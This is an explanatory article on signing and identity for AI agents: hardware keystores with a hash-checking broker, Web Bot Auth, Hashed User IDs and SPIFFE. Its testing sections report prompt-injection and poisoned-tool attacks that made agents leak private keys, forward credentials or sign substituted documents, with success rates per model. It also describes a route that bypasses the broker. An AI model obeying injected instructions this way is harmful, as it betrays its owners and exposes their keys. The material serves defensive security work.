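A build job on npm can make a new key for each release because Sigstore's certificate ties that key to the workflow. An AI agent that signs commits or contracts for its owner often needs a lasting key, because the people who check its signatures already have a specific public key. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) put such a key in a device that signs on request and does not release it. This prevents the agent from leaking the key, but an attacker can still try to make the agent request a signature, and most of the paper is about that problem.

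### Why software storage exposes the key

The simplest arrangement keeps the key in a plain file or an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Any tool that runs with the agent's permissions can read it. A software vault keeps the key elsewhere and supplies it when a program needs it. The key then sits in the memory of that program's container, the closed-off environment it runs in, and anyone who copies that memory gets the key. The strictest arrangement injects the key into an isolated container at run time and never writes it to disk, but an attacker with enough privilege to read another program's memory can still get the key.

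These arrangements differ in how long the key is exposed and who can reach it. None removes the exposure, because a program that signs on the main processor must have the key in memory while signing.

Sambrook and Sovio's example is OpenClaw, the agent that the fake Cline release installed. They write that an email caused it to leak private keys in under five minutes, but this account combines two separate events from early 2026.

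The five-minute figure comes from a demonstration. On 27 January, Matvey Kukuy, head of the agent security company Archestra, posted that he had emailed a prompt injection to an OpenClaw agent, asked the agent to check its mail, and received an OpenSSH private key from the machine. He also used the post to advertise his company's product. ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft* (2026) reproduces the post, which uses OpenClaw's earlier name, and Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* also describes the attack as a demonstration.

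The real theft used malware rather than prompt injection. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, found that the malware had copied OpenClaw's files from someone's computer, including the private key that the user's device signs with. The malware was searching for certain file types and folder names and had no component made for OpenClaw. The Hacker News reported this theft in the article that Sambrook and Sovio cite for the email attack.

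A hardware keystore would have helped in both cases. Kukuy's agent would have had no key file to send him. The malware could not have copied the signing key, but it also took an access token, which a signing device does not protect. Malware still running on the computer might also have used the keystore to sign.

### Keys that stay in the device

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device, often a card in a server or a separate box on the network, that generates keys and calculates with them internally. A smart card does the same on a chip that a person can carry, and a TPM on a chip in the computer. Programs can use all three through PKCS #11, a standard set of functions that the standards body OASIS maintains. Signing works like this:

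1. The program loads the device's PKCS #11 library, opens a session and logs in with a PIN.
2. It looks up a key by its label and gets back a handle, a number that refers to the key during that session. The handle is opaque, which means that it contains nothing of the key and is useless outside the session.
3. The program sends the handle and the data to sign.
4. The device computes the signature internally and returns only the result.

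Each private key has settings that control whether it can leave the device. Cryptsoft's *Private Key Objects*, a copy of part of the standard, explains that if a key's "extractable" setting is false, the device does not reveal the secret part in plaintext. A program can change that setting from true to false but not back. Someone can also import a key and mark it non-extractable, but a copy may survive in a file or backup. Sambrook and Sovio therefore reserve their strongest guarantee for keys the device generated itself.

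Their prototype signs with 2048-bit RSA or P-256, neither of which is a good choice now for a key that must last for years.

### The device cannot check intent

A keystore accepts a request if it comes through a logged-in session. The request doesn't show whether the owner wanted the signature or the agent was following instructions from a web page. In 2008, an intruder at Red Hat exploited the same weakness to get malicious copies of OpenSSH signed.

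The agent is a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers who used its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the company's billing file, which customers could not change. The lecture *Confused Deputy* describes the attack, in which a customer names the billing file as the debugging file and the compiler overwrites it. The operating system allows this because it checks only whether the compiler may write to that file.

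Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that carries its own permission. The customer would give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, so a customer who could not open the billing file could not have the compiler write to it. A PKCS #11 handle resembles a capability but is far too broad for this purpose, because a program with the handle can have any document signed.

PKCS #11 also has an option, off by default, that Cryptsoft describes as requiring the PIN for each use of a key. The option makes no difference if software supplies the PIN automatically. If a person types the PIN, they know that something is about to be signed, but most of these devices have no screen to show what it is.

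### An approved patch and a new fix

Sambrook and Sovio put a broker program between the agent and the keystore. The agent reaches the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. MCP has no access control of its own. The design assumes that an attacker may control what the agent does. OpenClaw's developers assume the same, and their *Security Policy* states that the model or agent is "not a trusted principal".

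Two examples show how the broker works. In one, a developer has reviewed an exact patch and asks the agent to apply and commit it unchanged. In the other, the developer asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and commit the result. Both requests go through five layers:

1. **Registration.** The operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, with their public keys and a list of the tools the agent may use.
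2. **Session.** The agent uses a one-time key to set up an encrypted session and receives a token. The token contains the agent's identity, its permitted tools, a limit on the number of signatures, an expiry time and the developer's exact request. This happens before the agent reads the repository, so nothing written there can alter the recorded request.
3. **Fixed rules.** The broker checks the tool and the signature limit. If the developer has registered a hash, it compares the document's hash with that one. It also marks the session if the agent has fetched a web page.
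4. **Judgement.** A second language model compares the recorded request with the proposed action and can reject it. Otherwise, a person must approve the signature if the session is marked, the model is unsure, or the developer registered no hash.
5. **Hardware.** The broker sends the document to the keystore and returns the signature to the agent.

Before the agent starts, the developer's own software computes the SHA-256 hash of the approved patch and registers it with the broker, using a command the agent cannot call. If a poisoned README file then leads the agent to submit something else, the hashes differ and the broker refuses it within a millisecond. The broker holds only one hash at a time, and registering another replaces it.

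The new fix does not exist when the agent starts, so there is nothing to hash. Once the agent has written the fix, the broker holds the request until a person approves it, and refuses if nobody answers in time. Write d for the document and h for the registered hash. Leaving aside the second model and the mark for web pages, the rule is:

Sign d if SHA-256(d) = h, or if no h exists and a person approves d.

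In Hardy's terms, the registered hash narrows a permission to sign anything to a permission to sign one document. This works only if the developer registers the hash before the agent reads anything that could mislead it. A matching hash shows only that the developer approved the patch, not that the patch is safe.

This is harder with real Git commits, because each includes a timestamp and the hash of the previous commit, neither of which is known when the developer registers the patch. The prototype therefore signs only the files and the commit message, so Git cannot verify its signatures without further work. Clerk's flour orders have the same problem, because each contains a random number and the time. The bakery could instead fix the mill, the delivery address and the price of €380 before Clerk reads any catalogue. A hidden instruction to deliver to a warehouse across town would then fail.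 Sambrook and Sovio suggest this approach for payments, with the operator fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

The broker protects a key only if every request for that key goes through it. With a small change to its settings, Git can also use a PKCS #11 device directly through OpenSSH, which skips the first four layers. An agent that can run Git commands on a computer set up this way could get signatures without passing any of the checks. Operators therefore need separate keys for people and agents, and should not allow the direct route on any machine the agent can reach.

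### Testing with poisoned documents

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design with attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They placed the text, which poses as an important message from the user, in material that the agent reads. Each of the agent's three ordinary tasks involved signing a contract. The attacker had four goals: two were to substitute a different document, one was to make the agent sign another document before starting its task, and one was to make it read out a private key.

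They ran each combination of task and goal four times on three models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 trials with the protections off, and another 144 with them on and the contract's hash registered. Without protection, 26 attacks succeeded, or 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.6% to 25.1%. Their published percentages give these counts:

| Model, protections off | Substituted document | Extra document signed first | Key read out | All attacks |
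|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 48 |
| Total | 16 of 72 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 26 of 144 |

With protection, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁴⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

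p = 1 − 0.05^(1/144) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%.

Sambrook and Sovio give 2.6% because they use the Wilson interval instead. Both figures treat the trials as independent, but the trials were four repeats each of 12 scenarios that shared one attack template. How the check works is better evidence than the count, because a different document has a different hash, so a substitution can succeed only if the broker is faulty or can be bypassed.

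The 26 successes also combine two experiments. In the key-reading trials without protection, the agent had access to an ordinary key file and there was no keystore. In the other 108 trials, the keystore was in place and only the broker's checks were off. Eighteen of those attacks succeeded, which is the evidence that moving a key out of the agent's reach does not stop its misuse.

The baseline is weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail, because Sambrook and Sovio instructed the models to follow all instructions without refusing and left out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which fell for only one attack in 48. Stronger models can also resist attacks for a long time. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Willison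 still advises against relying on this resistance where an attack could do irreversible damage.

Other tests support his caution. When Varonis, a security company, tested an OpenClaw agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the agent forwarded cloud and SSH credentials to someone who had emailed it posing as a team leader. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

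### Testing with poisoned tools

An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. A user's earlier approval of the tool may not protect against this. Sambrook and Sovio cite a 2025 flaw in the code editor Cursor, which kept trusting an approved tool configuration by name after someone had changed its contents.

Sambrook and Sovio first tried 60 poisoned descriptions from MCPTox, a public collection, on each model. These descriptions targeted general tools for files, web pages and email, and between 36.7% and 48.3% of them worked, depending on the model. When Sambrook and Sovio rewrote the collection's 32 templates to target signing, the rate fell to between 3.1% and 9.4%.

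They then wrote three poisoned tool descriptions specifically to redirect a signature, and tried each three times per model. Without protection, these succeeded in nine of nine trials on gpt-oss-120b, eight of nine on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and none on Qwen2.5-72B. With a registered hash, all 27 attempts failed. The broker compares the document that arrives for signing with the registered hash, so it doesn't matter whether an email or a tool description misled the agent.

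In another test, the agent had to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing, so there was no hash to register. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 trials on gpt-oss-120b and in all 30 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With protection, none of the 60 succeeded, because the broker required a person's approval before signing.

The second language model proved unreliable as a filter, so the guarantee depends on the fixed hash or, if there is no hash, on the person.

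### How much the person adds

The experiments did not test how well people decide which requests to approve. In the inbox attacks, each request for approval expired unanswered, and the broker treated that as a refusal. In a harmless version of the inbox task, the test software approved the request automatically. The results show that the broker requests approval before it signs, but a tired developer might still approve the attacker's document.

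People who get many such requests tend to stop reading them, and the prototype does not limit how many it sends. If an agent makes 40 commits a day and a careful review takes three minutes, the developer spends two hours a day on approvals. For work like this, the design offers little more than a hardware key that requires a person to approve every signature, as Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge. The fixed hash improves on approving every signature, because the developer reviews the document once and the agent can then sign it without interrupting anyone. But it covers only documents that exist before the agent starts, and people mostly use coding agents to write new code.

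The protections did not block legitimate work. Across the three models, the agents completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted, 10 with the protections on and 10 with them off. Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the session directly 80 times, and every attempt failed. They tried 20 times each to reuse an old one-time key, alter the token, replace the recorded request and exceed the signature limit.

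### Speed

Most of the tests used SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM and has no tamper resistance. Sambrook and Sovio confirmed that the same broker also works with a real TPM, but they did not repeat the attacks on it. The broker's checks do not depend on which device does the signing, so the results should carry over. The speed does not:

| | Emulator | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| One signature, without the second model | About 10 ms | About 350 ms |
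| One signature, with the second model | About 1.1 s | About 1.4 s |
| Average with 20 agents signing at once, without the second model | 0.17 s | 31 s |

With 20 agents sharing the TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed, mainly because signing was so slow that the agents' five-minute sessions expired. The second model was also a bottleneck, since one copy on one graphics card handled fewer than one request a second no matter how many agents were waiting. These speeds are acceptable for signing a developer's commits but too slow for a service that has to sign every web request.

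### What the design does not cover

Sambrook and Sovio exclude attacks on the operating system's kernel, the core that controls every other program. An intruder there could change the registered hash, or take the PIN from the broker's memory and send documents straight to the keystore. The key would still stay in the device, so the intruder could get no more signatures once the owner shut them out. A copied key file, however, would stay useful until its certificate expired or was revoked, so short-lived certificates also help limit the harm from theft.

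They also exclude physical attacks and attempts to work out the key from how long the device takes to sign. Physical attacks matter more for a TPM in a laptop than for an HSM in a locked room.

The broker's log is a weakness that an ordinary intruder could exploit. After a break-in, the owner needs to know which signatures to disown, but the prototype writes its records to an ordinary log, and anyone who can edit the file can delete an entry without leaving a trace. Sambrook and Sovio recommend that real deployments sign the entries or chain them with hashes. In a chain, each new hash covers the record rᵢ and the hash before it:

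eᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ₋₁ followed by rᵢ)

If each log record includes the hash of the previous one, deleting or changing an old record alters every later hash. An intruder who controls the broker could recompute them all, so the owner also has to copy the latest hash regularly to somewhere the intruder cannot change it, such as a transparency log. If the owner copies it every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour's records undetected.

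## ChatGPT agent: signed requests to websites

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent visits websites for its users from a browser on a remote server, and it signs its requests so that a site can tell it from an impostor. The signing method, Web Bot Auth, builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing parts of a web request, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9421 in 2024. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how automated visitors should use the standard. Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network delivers and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

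Without signatures, a site has to rely on weaker clues. A program names itself in a line called User-Agent, but it can write any name there. The site can also check the visitor's IP address, but agents often run on rented cloud servers, where several companies may share an address or use it one after another. The company that runs an agent, called its operator, could instead give websites a password, but Cloudflare calls this impractical because the operator would need a separate one for every site.

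### What the agent signs

Suppose Alder runs Clerk on its own servers, and the bakery asks Clerk to order flour through the mill's website. Alder signs for all copies of Clerk with one key, rather than giving each copy its own as in the earlier example. It publishes the public half of the key in a directory, a file at a fixed path on its domain, alder.example.

A web request has headers, which are labelled lines of information, and sometimes a body, such as a completed order form. Alder adds three headers:

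| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where Alder publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, with the times, key identifier, nonce and tag |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The text that Alder signs is called the signature base. Alder does not send it, because the mill's server can rebuild it from the request. For this order it looks like the following, with shortened hashes and without the https prefix on Alder's address:

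```
"@method": POST
"@authority": mill.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:mK4v…8Q=:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "alder.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796461200;expires=1796461260;keyid="q7Rf…x2M";nonce="Zk4T…9w==";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The POST method is for submitting something, and GET is for reading a page. The authority is the site's name, and the content digest is a hash of the body, which contains the order for 20 sacks. The two times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, are 9:00 and 9:01 a.m. UTC on 5 December 2026, so the signature is valid for one minute.

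### How the mill checks the request

1. **Fetch the key.** The server fetches Alder's directory over an encrypted connection or uses a saved copy. An impostor can't add a key to it without control of Alder's site. But the visitor chooses the address in Signature-Agent, and a malicious one might name a machine inside the mill's own network or an enormous file. Meunier and Major recommend limits on where the server fetches from, how much it accepts and how long it waits.
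2. **Match the key identifier.** The keyid is a hash of the public key, and the server looks for a key with that hash in Alder's directory. It must ignore keys that it saved from other sites. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on their own site, get the mill to save it, and then use it to sign requests in Alder's name.
3. **Check the tag.** It must be "web-bot-auth", which prevents someone from reusing a signature that Alder made for another purpose.
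4. **Check the times.** The present moment must fall between the two times, which limits how long a copied signature works.
5. **Check the nonce.** If the server has already accepted a request with this nonce, someone is replaying it.
6. **Check the signature.** The server builds the signature base from the request it received and verifies the signature with Alder's key. If someone has changed the path, the server's text will differ from the one Alder signed. The server also has to hash the body and compare the result with the content digest, because the signature covers only the digest.

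Write D for the set of keys in Alder's directory, pk for the matching key, B for the rebuilt signature base and s for the signature. The rule is:

A website accepts a signed request if it passes six checks. The public key must be in the key directory, and its hash must equal the request's `keyid`. The tag must be `web-bot-auth`, the current time must be between `created` and `expires`, inclusive, and the nonce must be new. The signature must also verify against the signature base using that public key.

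Alder signs its own address to stop a rival from taking credit for its good behaviour. Notes from the IETF (2025) record Jonathan Hoyland's warning that anyone can host anyone else's public key. A rival could therefore copy Alder's public key into its own directory and put its own address on a request that Alder had signed. Because Alder's address is in the signature base, changing it makes the signature invalid.

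The nonce check is optional and hard to enforce on a large website. If the mill has two servers with separate nonce records, a thief can replay a request on the server that has not received it. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and so suggests that signatures expire after about a minute. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, which would give a thief much longer to replay a request.

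### Signing only the site's name

Meunier and Major require the agent to sign only the site's name and the Signature-Agent address, not the method, path or body. Suppose Alder signs only these, with a 24-hour expiry, and Clerk reads the mill's price list. A contractor who can see the mill's server logs copies the three headers and attaches them to an order for 200 sacks. The signature still verifies, because the order goes to the same site. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders, but not from the people and companies that handle the request at the mill's end.

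| What the agent signs, besides its own address | What someone can do with a copied signature until it expires |
|---|---|
| Site's name | Send any request to that site |
| Site's name, method and path | Send the same kind of request to the same page, with different search terms or a different body |
| Method and full web address | Send the same request with a different body |
| Method, full web address and content digest | Repeat the same request, unless the site checks nonces |

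The minimum is low for practical reasons. Most automated requests only read a page and have no body. To hash a body, the agent must have all of it before it starts sending. Some intermediaries also reorder the query parameters in a URL, which invalidates a signature over the full URL. But a site that takes orders should require more, which it can do by refusing a request and asking the agent to sign additional parts.

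### Stolen keys and lookalike operators

Web Bot Auth has no revocation. If someone steals Alder's key, Alder can remove it from the directory, but each website keeps accepting it until its saved copy of the directory expires. Meunier and Major's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day. They also tell verifiers not to discard saved keys just because a fetch fails, since an outage at Alder would then make all its requests unverifiable. As with revocation lists, a thief may be able to keep using the key by blocking the fetch.

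Replacing a key is easier, because websites recognise Alder by its address. Alder publishes the new key beside the old one, starts using it, and later removes the old one. The same process should also make it easier to adopt stronger signature schemes. The key in the sample directory uses Ed25519, one of the schemes Valsorda suspects of being weakened.

An impostor can register a lookalike address such as a1der.example, publish a key there and pass all six checks, much as impostors publish lookalike packages on npm. To recognise ChatGPT agent, a site has to know which address belongs to OpenAI or rely on a company such as Cloudflare that does. Even then, prompt injection can lead the real agent to send a harmful order with a valid signature.

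### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and was using it to verify automated visitors by July, though no standard had been agreed. The IETF approved a working group that October, and the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is meant to become a standard, but the group can still change it.

Rijo lists several companies that sign their agents' requests to websites. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent, and Amazon signs those from Bedrock AgentCore, a service that provides remote browsers for other companies' agents. Google signs some requests from its own agent but calls this experimental. Google advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

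Meta appears to have started signing requests with less publicity. In October 2026, Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that detects automated traffic, wrote that Meta had been signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, and from a crawler (a program that collects web pages) since about 12 October. He gave no figures but said that the number of signed requests was relatively small. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Meta had not announced this and that its public instructions still described only IP addresses as a way to verify its crawlers.

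When an operator signs only some of its requests, a missing signature is weak evidence of an impostor. If Meta signed 5% of Muse's requests, a site that rejected unsigned requests would turn away 95% of Muse's genuine ones. Meunier and Major recommend that sites distinguish between a signature that fails verification and a request they cannot verify, for instance because the directory is unavailable.

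Most websites that use the signatures rely on a company that filters their traffic to check them. Cloudflare verifies signatures across its network, but it counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its key directory. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. Rijo also names Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that have added support for the protocol. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard built their systems for shopping agents on Web Bot Auth so that a network like Cloudflare's can verify an agent before the merchant deals with it.

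### Operator, product, instance or user

Suppose Clerk places two orders with the mill, one for the bakery and one for a café. The mill's server finds the same address, alder.example, and the same key for both. The times and nonces differ, but Alder chooses new ones for every request, so the mill can't tell from the signatures whether the orders are for the same customer.

| What the mill may want to identify | In this example | What Alder's signature shows |
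|---|---|---|
| Operator | Alder | Someone with a key that Alder publishes signed the request |
| Product or model | Clerk, and the language model it uses | Nothing |
| Running instance | The copy of Clerk that is serving the bakery | Nothing |
| User | The bakery | Nothing |

Alder could use a separate key and directory for each product, as Meunier and Major advise for operators that want to tell their agents apart. The mill would still have to trust Alder about which product and model each key was used for. Alder could also add a signed header naming the bakery, but the signature would show only that Alder had made the claim.

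Even a verified signature can leave an agent's operator unclear. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the infrastructure or remote browser service that an agent uses signs on its behalf. Amazon signs its remote browsers' traffic with the service's own key and plans separate keys for customers. Until it introduces them, a website verifying a request can tell that it came through Amazon's service, but not which company's agent was using the browser.

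Both companies could sign the same request. In Meunier and Major's example, an agent signs a request and a remote browser adds a second signature that also covers the first. The two signatures are evidence that the browser service forwarded a request the agent had signed, but they do not show that the agent authorised the service to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other standards.

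In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues had earlier suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Others could use it to look up information, which might include the system's safety certifications or the person to contact if it malfunctions. They thought the case was strongest for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. With an operator's signature alone, someone investigating a fraudulent order knows to contact Alder but depends on Alder's records to find the instance. Alder can keep better records by giving each running agent its own short-lived certificate inside the company, but the mill would not see those certificates.

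The level a site should identify depends on its purpose. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) distinguishes a piece of software from an instance of it and points out that some purposes may not require identifying the agent at all. To limit how many pages Clerk reads per minute, the mill only needs to recognise Alder. To settle a dispute over 20 sacks of flour, it needs to know who placed the order and what they allowed Clerk to buy.

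### Cloudflare's Hashed User ID

In November 2026, Cloudflare argued that websites need a way to deal with individual users behind a shared agent. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a remote agent as an intermediary that hides the user from the site. VPNs and other intermediaries have long done the same, but a site could block them and ask people to visit directly. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) summarises the company's case that this approach will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare thinks agent traffic may reach that level soon, but gives neither a date nor a figure for current agent traffic.

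Its proposed rule is that a site should be able to recognise a user and hold them accountable in the same way whether they visit directly or through an agent. Cloudflare is forming a coalition to take this to standards bodies, though it has not named the members. In the meantime, its customers can use Hashed User IDs, which Cloudflare introduced for dealing with fake and stolen accounts. Cloudflare makes each ID by hashing the username of someone's account on a site, and the result is different for each domain. Roughly:

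ID = H(domain, username)

Suppose 5,000 people order from the mill through Clerk, and one keeps placing false orders. If the mill blocks Alder's address, it loses the other 4,999 customers. If it blocks the Hashed User ID, Cloudflare can stop only that account's requests. The mill's own software can already identify the account behind each order, but the Hashed User ID lets Cloudflare filter by account before requests reach the mill.

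The ID identifies an account, and the person behind it can open another. It also doesn't help when Clerk reads public pages without logging in. Nor can the mill tell from the ID whether a customer placed a false order deliberately or their agent followed instructions on a malicious web page, because the ID would be the same in either case. The mill might want to ban the customer who did it deliberately and warn the one whose agent was misled.

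### The open-web objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes standards that would let websites identify bots cryptographically. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) argues on the EFF's behalf that people should be able to use automated tools to read public information. Journalists and researchers use these tools to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old copies of websites. Other tools help shoppers compare prices or make sites usable for people with disabilities.

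The EFF accepts that AI bots can overload a site and calls protecting sites from them a positive goal. It worries that a site could admit only the bots on an approved list and exclude competitors, dissidents or anyone who has not paid. A November 2025 presentation in the IETF's archive similarly predicted that sites would block their "opponents". Its examples included Walmart blocking Amazon, and X blocking a group that campaigns against online hate.

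Supporters reply that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature gives a site no information about the visitor and that their protocol provides no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. They also expect signatures to help small operators, because a dedicated block of IP addresses is expensive, while a researcher with a domain name can publish a key and build a reputation under it. At the IETF's 2025 meeting, Martin Thomson also described the purpose as giving bots a reputation that could earn them better service.

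Cloudflare adds that sites should judge visitors by their intent and behaviour, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A signature can help because it lets a site connect new requests with the same operator's past conduct.

The reply is accurate about the protocol, but it doesn't answer the EFF's point about how sites will use it. Sites could already block bots by IP address, but they risked excluding visitors they wanted. With reliable signatures, a site can admit ten chosen operators and refuse everyone else with much less risk of a mistake. A small archive can publish a key and still be refused. Commercial use also came early. According to Rijo, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme the day it began testing a system for charging crawlers. Cloudflare co-wrote the protocol, checks signatures for many websites and decides which operators count as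 verified, so its policies may matter more to a small archive than the wording of the standard.

Other proposals don't name the bot. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a July 2026 draft, starts from the concern that identifying every bot could harm the open web. Search Engine Journal describes Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare, Shopify and several browser makers support. A site with good evidence that a visitor is a real person gives their browser anonymous tokens, which the browser can show to other sites as evidence that a human is involved. The design is meant to prevent sites from using the tokens to track anyone. The tokens suit a site that wants fewer automated sign-ups, but they would not help an archive's crawler, which usually visits sites with no person present.

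### What agents reveal about their users

Signing with an operator's key helps protect users' privacy because requests from thousands of them look alike. If Alder instead gave the bakery's owner her own key and used it everywhere, her bank, her doctor's office and a site for job seekers would all receive the same key identifier. Anyone who obtained records from all three could link them. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used for tracking, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role.

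Flanagan thinks agents could expose more about a person than ordinary web browsing does, because their instructions contain the person's reasons and limits. A record of visits to airline websites reveals an interest in travel, but an instruction to an agent might ask for a cheap flight that suits the user's medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If standards require agents to pass along such instructions as evidence of what the user authorised, several companies might receive details that none of them needs.

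A site often needs to know that someone authorised a purchase, but not who. The mill could accept proof that the buyer had approved payment of up to €500, and learn only the delivery address. For repeat customers, Alder could give each site a different identifier for the same person, as Cloudflare's Hashed User ID does for accounts. Two sites could not then match their records by comparing identifiers, but they could still match them by an email or delivery address that appeared in both.

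Separate identifiers do not hide the user from the companies in the middle. Alder must know what the bakery's owner asked for to run Clerk, and Cloudflare must process her username to make the hash. A company that filters traffic for both her bank and her doctor's office might be able to link her visits to the two sites, even though the sites themselves cannot.

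## SPIFFE: a short-lived certificate for each running agent

Because Alder signs all its agents' web requests with one company key, it needs another way to tell those agents apart on its own servers. It could give each one a password or key file, but anyone who read the file could pose as the agent. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying each running program, or workload, without storing a secret for it in advance. A workload gets a name and a short-lived certificate after other software checks which machine it is on and how it is running.

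### From a machine to a certificate

A SPIFFE ID consists of a trust domain, such as alder.example, and a path, such as /clerk. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, software that implements the standard. SPIRE has a central server that issues certificates and a program called the SPIRE Agent on each machine. (The SPIRE Agent is ordinary software and involves no AI.)

An administrator first registers each workload. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry contains the SPIFFE ID, the machines where the workload may run, and one or more selectors, which are properties that the process must have. Clerk then gets its certificate like this:

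1. The SPIRE Agent proves which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it sends the server an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks it with Amazon. Elsewhere it might use a key in the machine's TPM.
2. The server gives the SPIRE Agent a certificate of its own and sends it the entries for that machine only.
3. The SPIRE Agent generates keys for those entries, and the server signs a certificate for each.
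4. Clerk starts and asks the SPIRE Agent for an identity over a local connection. It doesn't present a password.
5. The SPIRE Agent asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling and looks up its properties, such as its user account.
6. It compares these properties with the entries and gives Clerk the matching certificate and key.

Write S for the properties that the SPIRE Agent finds and R for the selectors in an entry. The rule is:

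Give the process the entry's identity if R ⊆ S.

The SPIRE Agent needs the server's public certificate beforehand, or an attacker could impersonate the server. If no platform can verify a machine's identity, the administrator can use a join token. The token is still a stored secret, but it expires as soon as the SPIRE Agent has used it.

An intruder who controls a machine's kernel can make any process there look like any other. But the server sends each machine only its own entries, so the intruder can't get identities that Alder registered only for other machines.

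### Two agents under one account

Suppose Alder runs Clerk and a second AI agent, Teller, on one server. Clerk orders supplies and Teller pays invoices. Clerk runs under user account 1001 and Teller under 1002, and each has its own entry:

| SPIFFE ID | Selector | Which process gets the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| alder.example/clerk | User ID 1001 | Clerk |
| alder.example/teller | User ID 1002 | Teller |

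If a malicious web page leads Clerk to ask for Teller's certificate, the SPIRE Agent finds user ID 1001 and returns only Clerk's.

Now suppose the administrator runs both agents under account 1001, with a single entry called alder.example/office. Both processes match it, so both get the same name. If the payment system accepts that name, Clerk can pay invoices too, and nobody can tell from the system's logs which agent made a payment. Every certificate check passes, because SPIRE has correctly applied an entry that was too broad.

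Running each agent under a separate account lets SPIRE tell the agents apart. It also helps protect their files, since programs under one account can usually read each other's. The administrator can also distinguish agents by adding selectors, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists several kinds, including the container image from which a process started.

Copies of one agent raise the same problem. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity distinguishes between the thousands of instances that may run from one configuration. But SPIRE gives the bakery's copy of Clerk and the café's copy different names only if they differ in a property listed in the entries. Alder could run each copy in a container labelled with the customer's name and register each label.

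### One hour or one year

By default, SPIRE replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime. If the lifetime is L and a thief copies the certificate and key at age a, they remain useful for L − a. Since a is never more than L/2, the thief has between L/2 and L. The averages below assume that a theft is equally likely at any moment and that nobody revokes the certificate:

| Lifetime | SPIRE replaces it after | Time left for a thief | Average |
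|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 9 months |

A one-year certificate gives the thief 8,760 times as long as a one-hour certificate. But a short lifetime helps only after the thief has lost access to the machine. Malware that still runs under account 1001 can keep requesting Clerk's latest certificate from the SPIRE Agent. An attacker may also finish before the certificate expires, since the TanStack attacker needed a stolen token for only seconds.

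Short lifetimes also make outages more serious. With one-hour certificates, workloads may start to lose their identities 30 minutes after the SPIRE server fails. An administrator can configure SPIRE to keep certificates usable through a longer outage, but the minimum setting is 24 hours and requires certificates that last at least 36. At these minimums, a thief could use a stolen certificate for between 24 and 36 hours.

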